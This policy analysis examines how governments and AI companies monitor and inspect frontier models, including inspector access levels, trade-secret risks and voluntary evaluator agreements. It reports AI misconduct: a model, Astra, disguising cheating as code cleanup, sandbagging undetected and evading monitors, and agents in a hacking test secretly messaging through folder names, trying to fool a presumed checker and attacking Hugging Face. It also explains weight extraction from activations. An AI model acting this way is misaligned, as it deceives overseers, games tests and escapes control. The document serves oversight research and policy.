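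An international agreement would be hardest to verify because each government would have to let foreign inspectors examine its companies' models. If a model's weights are public, anyone can inspect its design and test it without written reasoning. For closed models, inspectors might have to work under supervision on the developer's premises. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building the means of verification before they choose a kind of policy.

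### OpenAI's requests to lawmakers

In mid-July 2026, Lehane listed the core duties that OpenAI wanted in state law, and monitoring was not among them. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that staff had seen new kinds of failure in an internal model built for long tasks. The company paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding safeguards that included monitoring of entire runs. The Hugging Face attack exposed a further gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which was concentrated on the training and internal use that the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

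On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would look for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise it. Politico doubted that the changes could pass before the legislative session ended, according to The Next Web, which added that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training without a legal requirement. But three days before the request, OpenAI had announced that it already required monitoring for all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools.

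The company widened its request on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), it said the law should require developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that violate human intent or set boundaries. Developers would also have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". In other hazardous industries, companies often do this with a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

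The September wording would cover a coding agent that quietly weakened its own developer's safety tests, but the August wording would not, because no other organisation's security would be at risk. Neither version explicitly requires a developer to examine activations or the chain of thought, so a company might record only its agents' actions and claim to comply.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that such duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but adds that they may also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A monitoring rule with SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it could still favour OpenAI over a competitor that was just above the threshold and had not yet built a monitoring system.

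Monitoring would also be more useful to the public if companies had to report what it found. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, the United States had no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Companies that monitor thoroughly learn of more incidents that could embarrass them or lead to a lawsuit. This gives an advantage to companies that don't look, because they can honestly deny knowing of any. Requiring every frontier developer to monitor would remove that advantage. Tam wrote in *United States* in late November that the congressional proposals for mandatory safety rules had not yet become law.

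### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. In its tests, Astra performs a task and a second model answers a question about what it did. For example, the testers might slip Astra a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. The score, called g-mean², is

share of positive cases detected × share of negative cases cleared.

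A monitor that detects 80% of the cases where the hint mattered and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of them.

Astra's lower score came mostly from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, but Astra remained harder to monitor in two sets of tests. In some impossible coding tasks, Astra also described a cheating workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often wrote explicitly that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI did not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

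Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. It could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and just telling it about a monitor could make it write less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggests that it would still leave a trace on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defends the release on the ground that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. But if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it reveals less. Gizmodo points out that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile. That paper recommended that developers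 consider how their decisions affect such monitoring. OpenAI released Astra even though it knew the risk and had measured the loss.

### Method or result

One possible method rule would ban looped designs. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that progress in AI capabilities must not reduce the ability to scrutinise models. A ban would protect that ability, and inspectors could check compliance. But it might not have prevented the decline in Astra. OpenAI is "quite confident" that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought, and it was still investigating the cause. A ban would also make developers give up a large saving even if another method could monitor the looped model just as well.

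A rule that required companies to read every chain of thought would also fail, because a developer could comply fully while monitoring a model that often wrote no reasoning. The monitor would raise few alerts, so the developer's record would appear to improve even if its monitoring had become worse.

A duty to achieve a result avoids both problems. The developer would have to catch a set share of planted misconduct while wrongly flagging no more than a set share of harmless runs. The developer could read the chain of thought while that worked and rely more on probes if it stopped working, since a looped model still produces activations. OpenAI is studying activation monitoring as one alternative. If no technique met the standard, the developer would have to restrict the agent, for instance by removing its internet access or requiring a person to approve its actions. Companies would probably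 resist this restriction most, because it could make a finished product far less useful.

A regulator would need to design and interpret the tests carefully. In one OpenAI test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored as easier to monitor from its actions only because it hid the figures more clumsily. The card also reports that in 41% to 51% of samples from tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra wrote that it was being tested. The share depended on how much reasoning it was allowed. A model that recognises planted tests may behave differently in real work, so a regulator should change the tests often and base some of them on real incidents.

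A duty based on results might also take effect too late to preserve readable reasoning. A developer could adopt an opaque design, pass this year's tests, rebuild all its products around that design, and then fail next year's tests. The law should therefore add a narrow disclosure duty for any design or training method likely to make reasoning much harder to read. Before adopting one, a developer would have to give the regulator monitorability scores from before and after the change and show what would replace the lost information. OpenAI has said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not give a figure for that limit, and a law could require every frontier developer to file one.

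## Would inspection expose trade secrets or weaken security?

Inspection could expose trade secrets and weaken security, depending on what the inspector sees and where the work takes place. Companies have a strong case against handing over a copy of a model's weights, but a weaker one against letting inspectors run tests on the company's own computers. The dispute also affects monitoring, because a regulator could rely on a developer's monitorability scores only if an outsider could check them.

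*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned industry submission, objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access. It said this would go "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies admitted selected assessors on strict security and confidentiality terms. It favored arrangements that need no special access, such as bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. It also proposed dropping documentation duties that might reveal trade secrets, such as describing how a model's design departs from standard practice.

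While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google similarly told the EU that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than "direct access to source code", such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote the claim and call it unsubstantiated.

AI companies that object to inspection fear that it will reveal their methods to rivals, expose their model weights to theft, and produce findings that help attackers.

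### What would an inspector have to see?

A rival who wanted to copy a developer's methods would want to know which data the developer chose, how it filtered them, how it generated artificial training data and how it built the software around the model. An inspector could learn all this from documents and interviews without seeing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who reviews several developers might inadvertently pass on know-how. Courts would have to settle the separate question of whether forced disclosure also takes a company's property under the US Constitution.

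Much more limited access can also expose some secrets. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its design. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have extracted training data and trained cheaper imitations through ordinary customer access. A developer that sells its coding agent already takes those risks with every customer, so they are a poor reason to refuse a vetted inspector the same access.

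Theft of the weights would do more lasting damage, because the thief could run the model and strip out its safeguards. The simplest route is to copy the file from an inspector's computer, but an inspector can endanger the weights without ever receiving them. Much of a network's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get a new list *y*:

*y* = *Wx*.

Someone who sees enough pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W*. If *x* contains 8,192 numbers, as it does in one model that Goyal and colleagues tested, about 8,192 independent pairs would be enough. Each word or word fragment supplies one pair, so a few long transcripts might provide enough. Real networks include other operations that complicate the calculation. Still, Casper and colleagues warn that products of weights and activations may allow someone to rebuild a model's parameters, whereas a small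 subset of the weights probably would not. A rule that only prohibited copying the weights file would therefore not cover this risk.

Findings would help attackers only if the inspector discovered a weakness, such as a phrase that gets past a filter, and then published, leaked or misused it. Inspectors can discover weaknesses even with black-box access, so limiting them to inputs and outputs does little to address this concern, although deeper access would let them find more weaknesses. An evaluator could also misuse a version of the model without safety training, for example by asking it for help with a cyberattack.

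### The argument over black-box access in 2024

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Inspectors with only black-box access can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but they cannot try every input. If the coding agent inserts faulty code whenever it reads a secret sequence of three words, and the vocabulary is 50,000 words, an inspector would have 50,000³, or 125 trillion, sequences to try. Access to gradients lets an inspector calculate which changes to the input bring the model closer to the bad behaviour.

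Internal evidence can also suggest that a model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by echoing their political views. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of harmless replies. Their argument depends on what the techniques make possible, and they concede that interpretability methods are imperfect.

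Later that year, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which carries fewer risks than stronger access and shows how the system would behave in practice. They did not settle when an auditor needs more. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient, but neither measured how much each additional level of access would help.

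### What each level of access added

Sarah Cen later tried to measure this with Goyal in the November 2026 study that used small neural networks as auditors. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or the word probabilities behind that answer. Higher levels added hidden layers, which sit between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers trained the auditor 64 times for each combination of access, data and auditor size.

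In the fairness task, seeing more of the model reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger auditor reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the auditor was large enough to use them. Seeing more of the model probably helped so little because a fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, so they contain the information the auditor needs.

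The manipulation task simulated a dishonest company that returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. A bank could cheat this way by answering a question about an applicant it had refused with the result for a similar applicant it would approve. Across 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers measured the chance that the auditor would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

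An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is too low to rely on, although the average includes auditors with hardly any data. Cen's earlier point that black-box tests show how a system really behaves therefore holds only if the company returns the model's real answers.

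The four language models in the lie-detection task had public weights and ranged from 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset in which models judge simple factual statements after an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. The average AUROC for the largest auditors was as follows:

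| What the auditor saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The five deeper layers added little, and so did computing power: with 3,000 transcripts, making the auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

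The auditors saw only a compressed summary of the layer nearest the output. The researchers averaged its activations over the whole reply and reduced the 5,120 to 8,192 numbers to 256. They did this to suit small auditors rather than to protect secrets, but it would also prevent the simple calculation of *W* described above. In a separate check with a simpler classifier and 3,000 transcripts, using the uncompressed layer raised the score by 0.023 for Mistral's model and by less than 0.01 for the other three. A developer could therefore give an inspector a compressed summary of one layer with little loss of accuracy on this task. The researchers did not try to reconstruct a model from such summaries, so their safety still needs testing.

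### Can more data replace access?

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. A company that will not open its model might offer more queries instead, and the audit could be just as good. The study's results support this exchange when auditors look for fairness gaps, but not when they look for manipulation and see only final predictions, because extra data left the score at chance.

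In lie detection, whether extra transcripts can replace access to hidden layers depends on the model. On Mistral's model, an auditor scored 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.85 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. On Qwen's model, the scores were 0.88 and 0.98 respectively, so the extra transcripts did not make up for the missing layer. A law that set the level of access from tests on one model could require too much access from one developer and too little from another.

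The tests also differed from a real inspection in ways beyond the small size of the classifiers. The language models were real products, but they lied because somebody had told them to. The fully equipped lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training. In one kind, a model changed its answer to a hazardous question after the user stated a harmful purpose. On those lies, the detectors did no better than chance for two of the three models tested, and they did worse with access to hidden layers than with word probabilities alone.

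An inspector of the coding agent would have few examples of real sabotage to learn from, so this failure is more relevant than the 0.99 result. Access to activations would allow better tests but wouldn't guarantee that they worked. Before giving an inspector access to more layers, a developer could fairly ask the inspector to show that a detector recognises unfamiliar kinds of deception.

The study measured how much access helps the auditor but not how much it exposes the company's secrets. Allowing more queries also carries risk, since rivals can train imitations on a model's answers. The industry submission also objected to commitments to give evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing budget. If a company refuses to provide both activations and the resources that might replace them, the inspector cannot accept one in place of the other.

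### Matching access to the risk

The taxonomy that Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026 offers another way to set limits. It sorts access for tests of dangerous capabilities into three levels, each including the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions with safeguards removed | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, design of the filters | Minor updates, models with low systemic risk |
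| AL2 | Word probabilities, further training on the evaluator's data | Tool settings, methods of the company's own tests | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | Models whose release depends on the result |

Access at AL1 and AL2 would last at least 20 business days, and access at AL3 would last longer. Only AL3 includes a detailed account of the training data, so the risk of exposing a developer's training methods is much lower at the other levels. Even AL1 could help attackers, because the evaluator learns how the filters work. Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 "clearly within reach" of frontier developers. They also wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so neither side could cite a record of safe inspections or of leaks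 under such access.

The taxonomy partly conflicts with the idea of an exchange rate. Charnock and colleagues argue that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", because an evaluator who has the entire training set but can only send queries may still miss a hidden trigger. They do allow some trade-offs, since word probabilities can yield a firm result from fewer samples when time is short. Most of the disagreement is resolved by specifying what the test is for. More queries give a better estimate of an average, such as the bank's fairness gap, but do little to reveal one secret phrase among 125 trillion.

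### Working on the company's computers

The most direct protection against theft is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. Inspectors can then work remotely, writing tests and sending them through a programming interface. The developer's machines run each test on the real model and return only the result. Casper and colleagues compared the techniques that each kind of access permits, and copying the parameters was the only one on their list that required full white-box access rather than this remote form.

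One proposal would give the inspector complete access to a mock model and mock data. The inspector would develop and debug a test on these, then submit it to run on the real ones. This also protects the training data, but the inspector cannot immediately follow up on a surprising result. The developer may also see the test in advance, which is one reason the Commission can order a company to switch off its logs.

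Remote access needs a filter on the results it returns, or an inspector could request enough input-output pairs to recover the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer challenge a request and having someone else rule on it. That would be fairer than a company veto, though every dispute would take up the inspector's time.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that remote evaluation is vulnerable to model theft, tampering and the removal of data, including by hostile states. Their remedies include secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that process data without revealing it to the people running the test. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on large models.

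Inspectors can work in a secure room at the developer's premises, where they can examine the weights directly and change their experiments as they go, without taking anything away. The International Atomic Energy Agency does comparable work at nuclear facilities with more than 300 inspectors. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as "preferred but currently unfeasible" for general-purpose models. On-site evaluation requires travel, security checks and staff time from both sides, and inspectors depend on equipment that the developer controls.

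Inspectors can be on site and still have limited access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. A law that required only a visit could produce an equally narrow inspection.

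### Limiting what each inspector learns

Staged access protects both the training recipe and the weights by giving each person only what the current task requires. The developer can issue accounts that expire, divide duties among inspectors and record which files they open. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. But other team members who help write the report may then have to trust findings they cannot check.

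For the coding agent, an inspector might start with transcripts, ask for a compressed hidden layer if those looked suspicious, and examine the weights only if the evidence suggested a hidden trigger. But a company should not be able to refuse further inspection just because the first stage found no problem. In the manipulation task, an auditor who saw only final predictions could not detect cheating at all, so under that rule a dishonest company would escape further inspection.

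Confidentiality duties on inspectors can protect trade secrets and stop an inspector from publishing a working attack, but they do not stop intruders. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing summaries or redacted reports and sending the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Inspectors bound by these duties are less free to warn the public, and by October 2026 companies and reviewers were openly disputing publication. A sensible duty would cover the details that make an attack work but let inspectors disclose that a safeguard failed, so that a company could not hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

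Barring auditors from working for a developer's rivals is meant to protect know-how, the one kind of secret that technical barriers cannot contain. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and the industry. A permanent ban on serving two developers would shrink an already small pool of specialists. It would also make each evaluator dependent on a single client, and so perhaps reluctant to report unfavorable findings. Casper and colleagues note that developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, so employees may carry more know-how to competitors than auditors would. A company that accepts that risk in hiring has a weak case for a total ban, though it could reasonably ask that the same people not inspect two rivals in quick succession.

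### How financial auditors handle client secrets

Financial auditors routinely see information that could move a company's share price. According to Casper and colleagues, accounting firms protect it with formal training, nondisclosure clauses and terms of engagement written for each client. In the US, registered auditors must also follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to be independent of their clients, and the Securities and Exchange Commission acts against those who use financial information for personal gain.

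The comparison with financial auditing answers the claim that no company could safely let outsiders see its secrets, but it is less reassuring about theft. An accountant can check a bank's cash without being able to take it, and most confidential results lose their value once the company publishes them. Stolen weights would remain useful for as long as the model did. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, are a closer comparison for the worry that inspection would help attackers, because they also learn exactly where a client is weak. Brundage and colleagues cite them, along with potential buyers of a company, as outsiders who already receive sensitive information under controlled terms.

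AI evaluators sign nondisclosure agreements, but there is little public enforcement behind them. A developer can sue an evaluator that breaks its agreement, but that may not help much if the evaluator is a non-profit with few assets and the secret is already out. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers could, without outside legal structures, enforce protective measures as firmly against inspectors as against employees. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body that audits them and can revoke their accreditation. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could make secure handling of secrets a condition of an inspector's licence, so an inspector that leaked secrets would risk losing its business as well as being sued.

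## Can voluntary outside reviews take the place of a legal duty?

Voluntary reviews have given outsiders deeper access to frontier models than any US law requires. But they are a weak substitute for a legal duty, because the company chooses its reviewers, must agree to their questions and can end the arrangement. The evaluators who worked inside American AI companies in 2026 did so on terms those companies had accepted, since nobody yet holds the inspector's licence that the FRONTIER Act would create.

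The case for keeping outside reviews voluntary is that companies already invite evaluators and can change the terms faster than a legislature can amend a statute. OpenAI relied on the first point in March 2025, when it offered voluntary federal reviews in return for relief from state rules. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessments also help validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots, so the company has its own reasons to want them.

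METR's history supports the point about speed. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks readers not to treat its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it study their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. By July, a METR researcher was working with OpenAI's internal code, while Illinois's first mandatory audits were well over a year away.

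Voluntary terms also avoid locking in an outdated test. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and would be of little use for assessing a coding agent.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

On 12 September, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator.

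Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including review by independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Reuters reports that it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore claim to honour it by admitting one auditor for a week to answer one question. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports that in October, 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough.

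The AI Evaluator Forum had already published evaluators' own terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September that more than 200 researchers have since signed. The Forum asks companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control. It says no frontier company should own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree, and asks evaluators to disclose their methods, their access and the terms they accepted.

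Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Faculty's staff may do honest work, but a report that embarrassed Anthropic could damage a valuable partnership.

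Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations depend on money from the effective altruism movement and on people who move between evaluators and AI companies. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. When a company has also picked its evaluator, such ties make it harder for readers to rule out a softened report, though they don't prove that anyone has softened one.

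### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

The most thorough account of the July breach comes from a voluntary investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one prescribed flaw, but in an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, that flaw could not be used to break in. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they found they could leave one another messages in the names of folders in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

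METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Earlier accounts had said they were looking for the answers, but they had already worked those out. The agents believed that a second program would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents looked for a way to fool it.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They planned to stay for two days. During the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. To check this larger set, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and tried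 to find the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra visits brought the total to six days and made the report much better, but they depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A less cooperative company could have stopped after the two days it had promised, and the public would have had an account based on evidence the company had picked.

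Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded its agents' later break-in to the company's own infrastructure. The question of a pattern became important in November, when California sued OpenAI and Attorney General Bonta called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

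The investigators' access also fell short of what METR considers necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, which include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI the investigators read transcripts and spoke with nine staff members in some depth, but they could not query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

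The researchers' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

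METR took no fee, though it accepted what it estimated was roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's written standard on conflicts of interest cannot deal with this kind of leverage, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks for it.

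### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control. The parties also discussed preventing leaks of trade secrets by having employees watch the evaluators work and by barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

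By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that Reuters' report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

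The terms Anthropic announced a week later matched its reply. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it would give a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval.

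Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe each removal and say whether it was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators. METR is alone in the top tier, which has the deepest access. METR and evaluators in the middle tier may publish without Anthropic's approval, but SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs permission to publish its results.

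OpenAI's account of its standard practice fits some of its contracts better than others. In June, METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's agent monitoring system. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The late-August Hugging Face report did come with a public statement about redactions.

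OpenAI applied three different publication rules to the same evaluator in one summer. If a METR report doesn't mention a problem, readers can't interpret the omission without knowing the terms of the contract. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of permanently stationing examiners in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but the law requires banks to accept their examiners, and Anthropic has no comparable duty to keep METR.

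### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI models for safety risks, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | One run; a second assessment, of the monitors, still under negotiation |
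| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, staff | Four months; OpenAI may redact evidence |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, staff | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
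| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to what mandatory interpretability would require. Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, which no US law yet compels a company to allow, and will publish some of what they learn. But thezvi thinks the work looks much like a contractor's, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator could not treat it as an independent check.

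METR's agreement is narrower than the assessment it had proposed. In October, METR had written that independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones, which quotes the proposal, reports that this access included training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the chosen run, so the assessment would probably miss it if the coding agent learned to sabotage its developer's work in another run.

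Apollo's terms include an unusual rule on interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored an alert, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably protects against hearsay, and it at least lets readers see where OpenAI would not cooperate. OpenAI may also redact evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable.

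The four agreements provide less access than Altman had promised nine weeks earlier. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers and chooses which employees they may speak to. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access after Altman's public pledge. OpenAI had already responded to some of this criticism when it described the agreements as a first phase, said the assessors had helped to shape the procedures and noted that the field had no standard terms for embedded work.

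thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois's auditors will have to check that, although they may never look at a model's activations. The voluntary reviews and the one audit duty in state law therefore mostly cover different things, and neither can replace the other.

### Which weaknesses could a statute cure?

A statute could stop companies from withdrawing from outside reviews, bind developers that never volunteered, and set a minimum scope for the reviews. For example, it might require a developer to preserve every model involved in a serious incident and let investigators query it under security controls. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have locked away the model that attacked Hugging Face, but METR would have been able to run experiments on it.

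The dispute over publication would matter less if evaluators sent an unredacted report to a regulator, as inspectors would under the FRONTIER Act. The company could still protect its secrets from competitors, and an official could see whether a redaction hid a danger. Reuters' sources say that the information companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. A law can't remove that overlap, but it can let someone other than the company decide what to withhold.

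Legislators would have to deal separately with the evaluator's wish to be invited back. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own inspectors, so an inspector could still worry about losing a client. Having a regulator assign inspectors would remove most of that worry. Rules on inspectors' recent employment and pending job offers would also help, as long as enough people remained eligible to do the inspections. Bak-Coleman finds that the Forum's standard has gaps in both areas.

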